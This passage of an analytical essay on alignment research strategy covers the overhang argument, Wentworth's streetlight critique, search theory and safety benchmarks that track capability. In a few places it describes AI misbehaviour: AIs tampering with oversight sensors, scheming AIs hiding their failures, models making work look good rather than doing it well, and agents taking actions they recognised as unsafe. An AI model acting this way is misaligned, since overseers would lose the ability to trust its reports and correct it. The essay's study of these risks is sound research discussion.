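Christiano also argued that some acceleration is good because it makes later progress less abrupt by reducing overhang, which is unused potential, such as spare computing power, that somebody could later exploit quickly. Suppose the computing power a developer can afford doubles every year, but developers keep their training runs the same size for four years. Somebody could then train a model with 16 times as much computing power, without anyone having built the models in between.

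Strictly speaking, this is a sudden rise in inputs, not a jump, but it harms research that relies on intermediate systems just as much. Unused ability in existing models can cause a true jump, because a cheap new training method might bring out unnoticed skills. Christiano thought that avoiding human feedback would have created such an overhang, because people would have kept underestimating language models and then rushed to catch up once they saw their mistake.

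So anyone who expects a jump has to decide whether this argument is right. If it's wrong, empirical work that makes models more useful now may bring a jump closer instead of making one less likely.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives the fullest version, a charitable reconstruction of OpenAI's strategy by outsiders who don't fully believe it. It adds that only a few companies, all Western, lead the field, which should make coordination easier now than later. It also argues that time with very powerful systems is worth more than time before they exist. One reader guessed that a pause might gain six months now but lose three later, and another guessed that the later time is ten times as valuable for alignment research. If both guesses are right, hurrying gives up six months now for three later months that are worth thirty of today's.

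A different reader objected that companies can choose to hurry but can't choose gradual progress, which depends mostly on the technology. The reader then imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, hurrying lowers the chance of survival from 1% to zero, and in the other it raises the chance from 5% to 50%, so hurrying is much better on average. This is the argument from tractability applied to the pace of development. The result depends almost entirely on the rise from 5% to 50%, for which the reader offered no evidence.

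Shah made a more cautious version of the argument in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. He said that hardware, algorithms and companies' willingness to spend might all keep growing during a pause. Dangerous systems would then arrive on the same date, and safety researchers would have had less time with the models just beyond GPT-4. He called this only plausible, and he favoured a worldwide slowdown if somebody could enforce it.

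Ngo thinks people used the overhang argument to justify speeding up whatever they already wanted to work on, assuming that some other limit would slow progress later. But safety-minded people found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness. That left chip supply as the main limit, and investors are now spending enormous amounts to expand it. Ngo recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that faster algorithmic progress would relieve an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman was planning to raise huge sums for chip factories.

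The argument looks weaker still if AI can improve itself rapidly on existing chips. In that case, Ngo argues, all the work people justified by the hardware overhang has brought runaway progress closer, though he doesn't expect this to happen. One commenter replied that supporters had always accepted that runaway progress would come sooner, but expected it to go more slowly with fewer chips, leaving more months at each dangerous level of capability. Another answered that self-improvement now looks likely to coincide with the steepest growth in hardware spending, so the attempt to use up the overhang came at nearly the worst time.

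Marks finds most of Christiano's arguments solid in retrospect but thinks the ones about overhang look bad or half-baked. Another commenter, who used to find the overhang arguments extremely convincing, now doubts that delaying the excitement over language models by four years would have made later progress much faster.

Speeding up AI can create unused potential as well as use it up. ChatGPT showed the public what language models could already do, which removed one source of surprise. It also attracted money for chips, and a new training idea in 2027 could run on all of them. So the overhang argument is a weak defence of a popular product, and is strongest for work that reveals what existing models can do without leading companies to spend more on the next ones.

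Christiano may expect less gradual progress than he used to. According to a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, he now gives only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, which he defines as the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. This suggests that years of rapid, public progress have not made him confident of a gradual transition, though it is not a forecast of a jump.

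### What acceleration does to the ranking

The dispute over weeks matters more once it is in the units of the example. Suppose that a year's delay before a jump would add 10 percentage points to the chance of surviving it, and that some line of empirical work takes 30 researcher-years. If the work brings the jump forward by four weeks, each researcher-year costs about 0.03 points. If it brings the jump forward by sixteen weeks, each costs about 0.1, which turns the example's benefit of 0.05 into a harm of the same size. Empirical work then scores

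0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × (−0.05) = 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16

The score is now 0.16, down from 0.24 and below theory's 0.18. The break-even chance of a jump falls from 86% to 78%, so someone who thinks a jump is 80% likely should now prefer theory. If lost time takes away the same 0.1 points in a gradual world, the score drops further, to 0.14. The extra 0.1 points assumed earlier for tools, institutions and trained people would bring 0.16 back up to 0.24, but the same bonus could apply to work that doesn't speed up AI.

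An overhang affects the calculation differently, by changing the probability of a jump. On the earlier figures, a year of empirical work that lowers that probability by a tenth of a percentage point scores about 0.29 instead of 0.24, while raising it by the same amount cuts the score to about 0.19 and removes most of the lead over theory. Nobody can estimate one researcher's effect on the chance of a jump to within a tenth of a percentage point, or even be sure whether it raises or lowers that chance.

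### Which experiments are likeliest to speed up AI

A single figure for acceleration hides large differences between projects. A contributor to a paper on "safetywashing" reported under Ngo's history that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they tested correlated closely with general capability. These included benchmarks for matching human preferences. A researcher who improves a model's score on one of them may mostly be making the model more capable. The contributor wants the correlation with capability published for every safety benchmark, and funders could easily ask for it.

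Methods for improving AI answers on tasks where no program can check them probably speed up AI most. Ngo expects getting good answers on such tasks to be the next big bottleneck for capabilities, and he suspects work on supervision will be good enough to train current models but not to oversee much stronger ones. He also objects to automating alignment research, because an AI that can do it can do capabilities research as well. He says that if people had been pursuing such automation a few years ago, they could easily have invented reasoning models. The agents that Wen and colleagues used to improve weak-to-strong training are a current example of this risk. Supporters reply that alignment research will need such agents anyway, but that doesn't show safety researchers should be the ones to improve them.

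Monitoring adds little to what a model can do, but it can speed up AI indirectly, since a company that trusts its monitors may release agents it would otherwise have kept back. Marks says work on production models is often interchangeable with capabilities work, because a company can assign people with no special interest in safety to do it. He still wants many safety researchers to get some experience of this production work, so that they notice simple improvements and can deploy new safeguards quickly.

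Demonstrations of misbehaviour look safer, though one reader of Christiano's retrospective argued that a realistic example of an AI that turns on its overseers needs some of the abilities that would make a future system lethal, so trying to build one advances those abilities. This worry is more serious for researchers who train a new agent than for those who study a model that a company has already released. For example, the re-runs of Mythos 5 gave Anthropic a better explanation of an incident without requiring a more capable model.

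Even careful observation can turn up something useful to developers. Ngo reports that a researcher known as Janus knew more than a year before most people that language models do better when prompted to reason step by step, but did not publicize it widely. Jan Kulveit says that his research group discussed several obvious ways to improve language models in early 2023 and wrote nothing about them. He adds that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take, and that the group had trouble keeping staff and finding money, although its funding has improved in 2026.

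Marks asks himself whether it would be good for every AI developer to know his results. This test is useful because a result that helps only if one company keeps it secret probably gives that company an advantage in the AI race. He admits that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work makes models more commercially valuable.

The projects that speed up AI most are often the ones companies would do anyway, because commercial value leads to both. Suppose a project scores 0.16 after counting acceleration, and companies would have done half of it without help. The help then accounts for only half the benefits and half the harms, so the score falls to 0.08, less than half of theory's 0.18. A project that tests safeguards no company is checking and does little to improve products could still score close to the original 0.24.

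## Whether this is searching where the light is

Companies pay for the alignment research that helps their products, but John Wentworth thinks people drift towards convenient problems even without commercial incentives. His *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December 2024, opens with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most people in AI safety are similarly working on easy problems instead of the ones that might decide whether humanity survives. A critic could say that the argument from tractability, which holds that people should work where effort makes the most difference, is a formal version of the drunk's excuse.

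### How a field could end up under the lamp

Wentworth imagines two newcomers, each with a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge and comes to understand why it is hard. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate and produces small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but they can hardly measure whether it affects humanity's survival.

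This kind of selection can have a large effect even if everyone is sincere. Suppose equal numbers of people start on hard and easy problems, and each year 20% of those on hard problems and 80% of those on easy problems stay. After three years, people on easy problems outnumber those on hard ones by 64 to 1, regardless of how valuable the work is.

Companies select theories as well as people. Wentworth describes a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. Sam consults an Eliezer, whose view rules out racing, and a Paul, whose view Sam could stretch to allow it. Sam adopts a version of Paul's view that is more permissive of racing than Paul's own.

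Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because he also sees individuals turn away from hard problems. His example is Carol, who notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so that some failures would leave no trace. She wonders whether anyone could manage without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, and within seconds goes back to something easier. Afterwards, she may excuse this by adding a simplifying assumption and saying the problem is impossible without it, or by saying that later AIs will do the hard part. Wentworth thinks that most often she never asks whether the easier work helps, because her friends treat it as useful. The first excuse closely resembles the argument from tractability, although giving gradual worlds more weight is different from assuming we are in one.

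He puts most of the blame on recruitment through student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can. He thinks these clubs bring in ordinary science and engineering undergraduates who lack the background to start on the hardest problems. He would recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and give them a community mostly separate from the present field. He later explained that he valued physicists' wide knowledge of applied mathematics more than their raw intelligence. His model was the theory conference ILIAD, where many attendees seemed to see ways of tackling the hard problems.

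Some of this diagnosis looks wrong. According to a commenter's figures, only about 20% of fellows in recent MATS programmes were undergraduates, and student groups ranked sixth among sources of applicants. Another commenter doubted that physicists' success would carry over, because physicists can usually check a theory against experiments. Where they can't, as in string theory, they still argue about whether the work deserves funding. Gietelink Oldenziel, one of ILIAD's organizers, shared some of Wentworth's concerns but found his blanket dismissals silly.

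The selection itself is easier to believe. A doctoral student in physics commented under the post that they wanted to help but had no project in mind, and that their only lead was applying to MATS, which sounded to them like a great way to end up doing streetlight research. One person agreed that the fellowship would push them that way, while another replied that the student could use it to learn the field and then work on something else.

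### Bad reasons and wrong answers

Wentworth claims that experiments on current models won't solve the problem and that researchers chose this work for bad reasons. He argues for the second claim but mostly takes the first for granted, referring readers to his earlier posts and to Soares's 2022 survey. He even concedes that the same selection would operate if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

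So he could be right about the researchers' motives and still underestimate their work. A drunk who searches under the lamp only because he can see there may still have dropped his keys there. Likewise, a researcher who chose to work on debate because it leads to publications may be developing a method that people will need.

If people would have gone into empirical work whether or not it was valuable, an outsider can't judge its value by how many clever people do it. But their bad reasons don't show that the work lacks value. Ngo's complaint about rationalization has the same limit, since a convenient argument can still be sound.

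Theorists can also choose their work for bad reasons. One commenter was half tempted to call all theoretical work streetlighting, because its toy models leave out the troublesome details of real systems. Another guessed that sticking with a doomed approach had done as much harm as streetlighting, and pointed to leading agendas from 2018 that had made little progress. A commenter whom MIRI had once supported blamed its extreme pessimism for putting people off theory and tempting them to assume that MIRI was wrong.

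One commenter objected that if Wentworth were right, he should be able to convince researchers at places such as Redwood Research, METR and ARC that their agendas are doomed, and was fairly sure he couldn't. The commenter reasoned that these researchers are smart and care about the outcome, so they would want to know if their work obviously couldn't help. Wentworth had already answered this in his post, where he argued that anyone who is flinching will find a new excuse whenever somebody argues them out of the old one.

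This answer makes every failure to persuade count as evidence for Wentworth's view. It may still be partly true, since few people want to hear that their job is pointless. But another commenter had found that researchers are often receptive when a critic reads their paper and discusses how the work could prove ineffective, and that some change direction. The commenter thought critics mostly repeat their general objection without connecting it to the details. Wentworth could make a stronger case by convincing experts who have no job at stake, or by predicting which results will fail on the next generation of models.

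### When to search under the lamp

A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritization by tractability. Search theory, a branch of mathematics, offers a way to tell the difference. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, describes a searcher who wants to find an object as quickly as possible and may overlook it even in the right place. Let *p* be the current probability that the object is in a given place, *q* the chance that one search there finds it if it is there, and *t* the time the search takes. The best place to look next is the one with the highest value of

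*p* × *q* / *t*

After a failed search, the probability that the object is in the place just searched falls from *p* to

*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

and the probabilities of the other places rise to make up the difference.

Suppose the drunk thinks there is a 10% chance that his keys are under the lamp and a 90% chance that they are in the park. If they are under the lamp, an hour's search finds them 60% of the time. If they are in the park, where it is dark, an hour's search finds them 1% of the time. The table gives his chances if he starts under the lamp and keeps failing:

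| Failed hours under the lamp | Chance the keys are under the lamp | Chance of finding them in the next hour, lamp | Chance of finding them in the next hour, park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6.0% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.96% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.99% |

The drunk is right to start under the lamp, even though he is 90% sure that he lost his keys in the park. Three hours under the lamp give him a 9.4% chance of finding them, and he would need about eleven hours in the park to do as well. If he hasn't found them after those three hours, he should leave, because even searching under the lamp forever would then give him only a 0.7% chance of finding them.

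Tractability can therefore justify starting under the lamp but not staying there. The searcher's initial estimate of where the keys are changes the plan less than one might expect. If he thought there was a 50% chance they were under the lamp, he should leave after five failed hours, and if he thought there was a 90% chance, he should leave after seven. He should start in the park only if he puts that chance below about 1.6%. So two researchers could disagree strongly about whether experiments will solve alignment and still agree on what to do first, as long as both would notice when the experiments failed.

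The chance of success in a single search matters more. If an hour under the lamp would find the keys only 5% of the time when they are there, the first hour has a 0.5% chance of finding them, and the drunk should begin in the park. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) compares the chance of success a searcher believes they have with the true chance, and the two can differ even when the search plan is the best possible given the searcher's beliefs. Researchers could easily misjudge their chance of solving alignment if they estimate it from how often their experiments produce a publishable result.

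### How research differs from looking for keys

Researchers can extend the light. Suppose the drunk could spend ten hours setting up a lamp in the park, which would raise his chance of finding the keys there from 1% to 20% an hour. He would never do this if he followed the search rule, which is based only on his chances in the next hour, because he can't find any keys while he is setting up a lamp. If he has 20 hours and follows the rule, he spends three under the old lamp and 17 in the dark, with a 24% chance of success. Setting up the new lamp first gives him an 80% chance. If he has only ten hours, setting up the lamp leaves him no time to search.

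Leo Gao replies to Wentworth that some empirical work may be a lamp of this kind. He recalls that many older researchers in language and vision dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that made no progress on real intelligence. The early networks did often fail at basic reasoning, but they turned out to be big progress, and approaches that went after intelligence more directly did no better. Gao thinks interpretability may now be where language models were at the time of GPT-2, when nobody could tell whether a program that wrote amusing stories was a step towards AGI.

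Gao also estimates that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, are useless for building AGI, yet AI is progressing alarmingly fast. Wentworth answered that in alignment the bad work is also the most popular. Gao replied that this was long true of capabilities research too, since many academics disliked GPT-2 and few people noticed some of the most important papers when they came out.

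Wentworth and Gao nearly agree about interpretability. Wentworth doesn't usually count it as prosaic alignment, and thinks it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. But he dismissed four other kinds of work that Gao thought promising, including studies of how neural networks generalize and demonstrations of deception in models built to show it. He called them basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people, apart from some singular learning theory. He said frightening demonstrations might help politically, though.

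Gao's comparison shows that shallow-looking work can still lead to progress. It doesn't show how often this happens, because he chose language models after they had succeeded. Their developers could also measure each year whether the models had improved, but nobody has an equally good measure of progress towards aligning a superintelligence. And if a jump is near, interpretability may take too long to help, as would a theory of agency that takes decades.

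Another difference is that researchers may find something that only looks like the solution. Suppose that in the first hour under the lamp, the drunk has a 6% chance of finding his own keys and, if he doesn't, a 10% chance of finding a stranger's set that looks the same. If he finds a set in that hour, there is only about a 39% chance that it's his, and if he goes home with the wrong one, he stops searching. Current models make this mistake easier. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems as improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work is hard to check. Someone using them for alignment research may think it is going well and find out later that it wasn't.

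The drunk also lost his keys by accident, whereas Lidbetter mainly studies games in which somebody hides the object on purpose. Someone hiding the drunk's keys could make the lamp and the park equally good places to start by leaving them under the lamp only 1.6% of the time. Training can have a similar effect if it removes only the failures that people can see, and an AI that schemes would hide its failures deliberately. A researcher who takes this seriously should put the chance of finding the worst problems in the light well below 10%.

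### Whether safety scores just measure capability

If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, people may take credit for progress that would have come anyway. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found this problem in about half of the safety benchmarks they tested. They collected the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general capability and looked for the single combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, so they used it as a measure of capability. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

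| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Conversations that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Confidence that matches accuracy (one of two measures) | 0.20 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three kinds) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

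For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A jump in capabilities would probably raise the scores at the top of the table without help from safety researchers. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to work on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow. The bottom of the table is a reasonable place to look for those problems.

This supports Wentworth's complaint about easy targets but not his remedy. Ren and colleagues found that verbal arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would track capability. They consider alignment theory a counterproductive way to set priorities and want more measurement.

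Their method still seems to work on recent models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' scores. But scores on newer tests of how models behave, rather than what they know, are less closely tied to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to behave dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among both the most capable and the worst-behaved models, while Claude Sonnet 4, also highly capable, behaved much better.

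Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. Scores on two standard knowledge tests had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 with 40 models, so more knowledgeable models may not actually behave worse. Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. Developers' training choices may matter, but the comparison can't establish the cause.

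These newer benchmarks have other faults. Wang and colleagues found that three of them ranked the same 18 models differently. In one, models read records of agents' actions and judge whether they were unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results. Another benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe behaviour, and its top score went to Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least knowledgeable models in the comparison. That model may have scored well partly because it was too weak to complete the harmful tasks, in which case the score would be weak evidence that a stronger successor would be safe.

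*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also found contradictory rankings, and notes that in several benchmarks, agents recognized that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and recommends mapping what such tests can't measure. Such a map would be especially useful to people who expect a jump, since their main worry is a problem that no current test covers.

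According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models are better aligned, for instance in following their developers' written specifications, but the improvement is not enough to match the higher stakes. So the criticism that safety benchmarks only measure capability was about half right in 2024 and fits the newer tests of behaviour less well. It is much less clear what we can infer about a far more capable system from a good score on those tests.

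### What would count as a failed hour

Unlike the drunk looking for his keys, alignment researchers usually end a project with some result, so the field needs another way to recognize failure. In the comments, Wentworth suggested asking whether the work is general enough to stay relevant once people have solved the rest of the problem in ways nobody can yet predict. That is the right standard, but nobody can check beforehand whether work meets it. Another critic accepts that research may start in the light, but complains that prosaic alignment isn't moving into the dark quickly and that its researchers don't seem very worried about this. People can check progress of this kind from year to year by seeing whether new methods work on models and problems where the old ones failed.

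By this standard, the method that Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4 failed, while those that Chen and colleagues re-ran on larger models did not. Researchers could also estimate their chance of success more directly by having one team plant a flaw in a model and another team look for it without knowing what it is. If the second team usually fails, then finding no flaw in a real model is weak evidence that it has none.

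Failures are useful to other people only if they hear about them. Suppose ten people in turn spend an hour under the lamp, find nothing and keep quiet. An eleventh person would still put the chance that the keys are there at 10%, when it should be below one in 80,000. One of Wentworth's readers suggested that alignment researchers publish their null results for this reason. Reporting failures matters for theory too. Alice's months on a hard problem gave her a much better understanding of why it is hard, and nobody else learns that if she leaves without writing it down.

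A run of successes doesn't settle the matter either. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that alignment could still be as difficult as the Apollo programme, and that people have seen little evidence against this. If capabilities jump suddenly, methods might pass every test until the jump and fail only then, so researchers would have no earlier failures to warn them that they were searching in the wrong place.

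People who expect a jump can't wait for that failure before changing course. They could decide before an experiment what result would make them stop, such as a method failing on two successive generations of models or a safeguard missing most planted flaws. Funders could ask for this in every grant application, including those from theorists. A theorist might agree to stop if, after three years, a particular definition still isn't precise enough to prove something with. Without such a commitment, researchers can go on producing results indefinitely, and neither they nor their funders will know whether they should have worked on a different problem.
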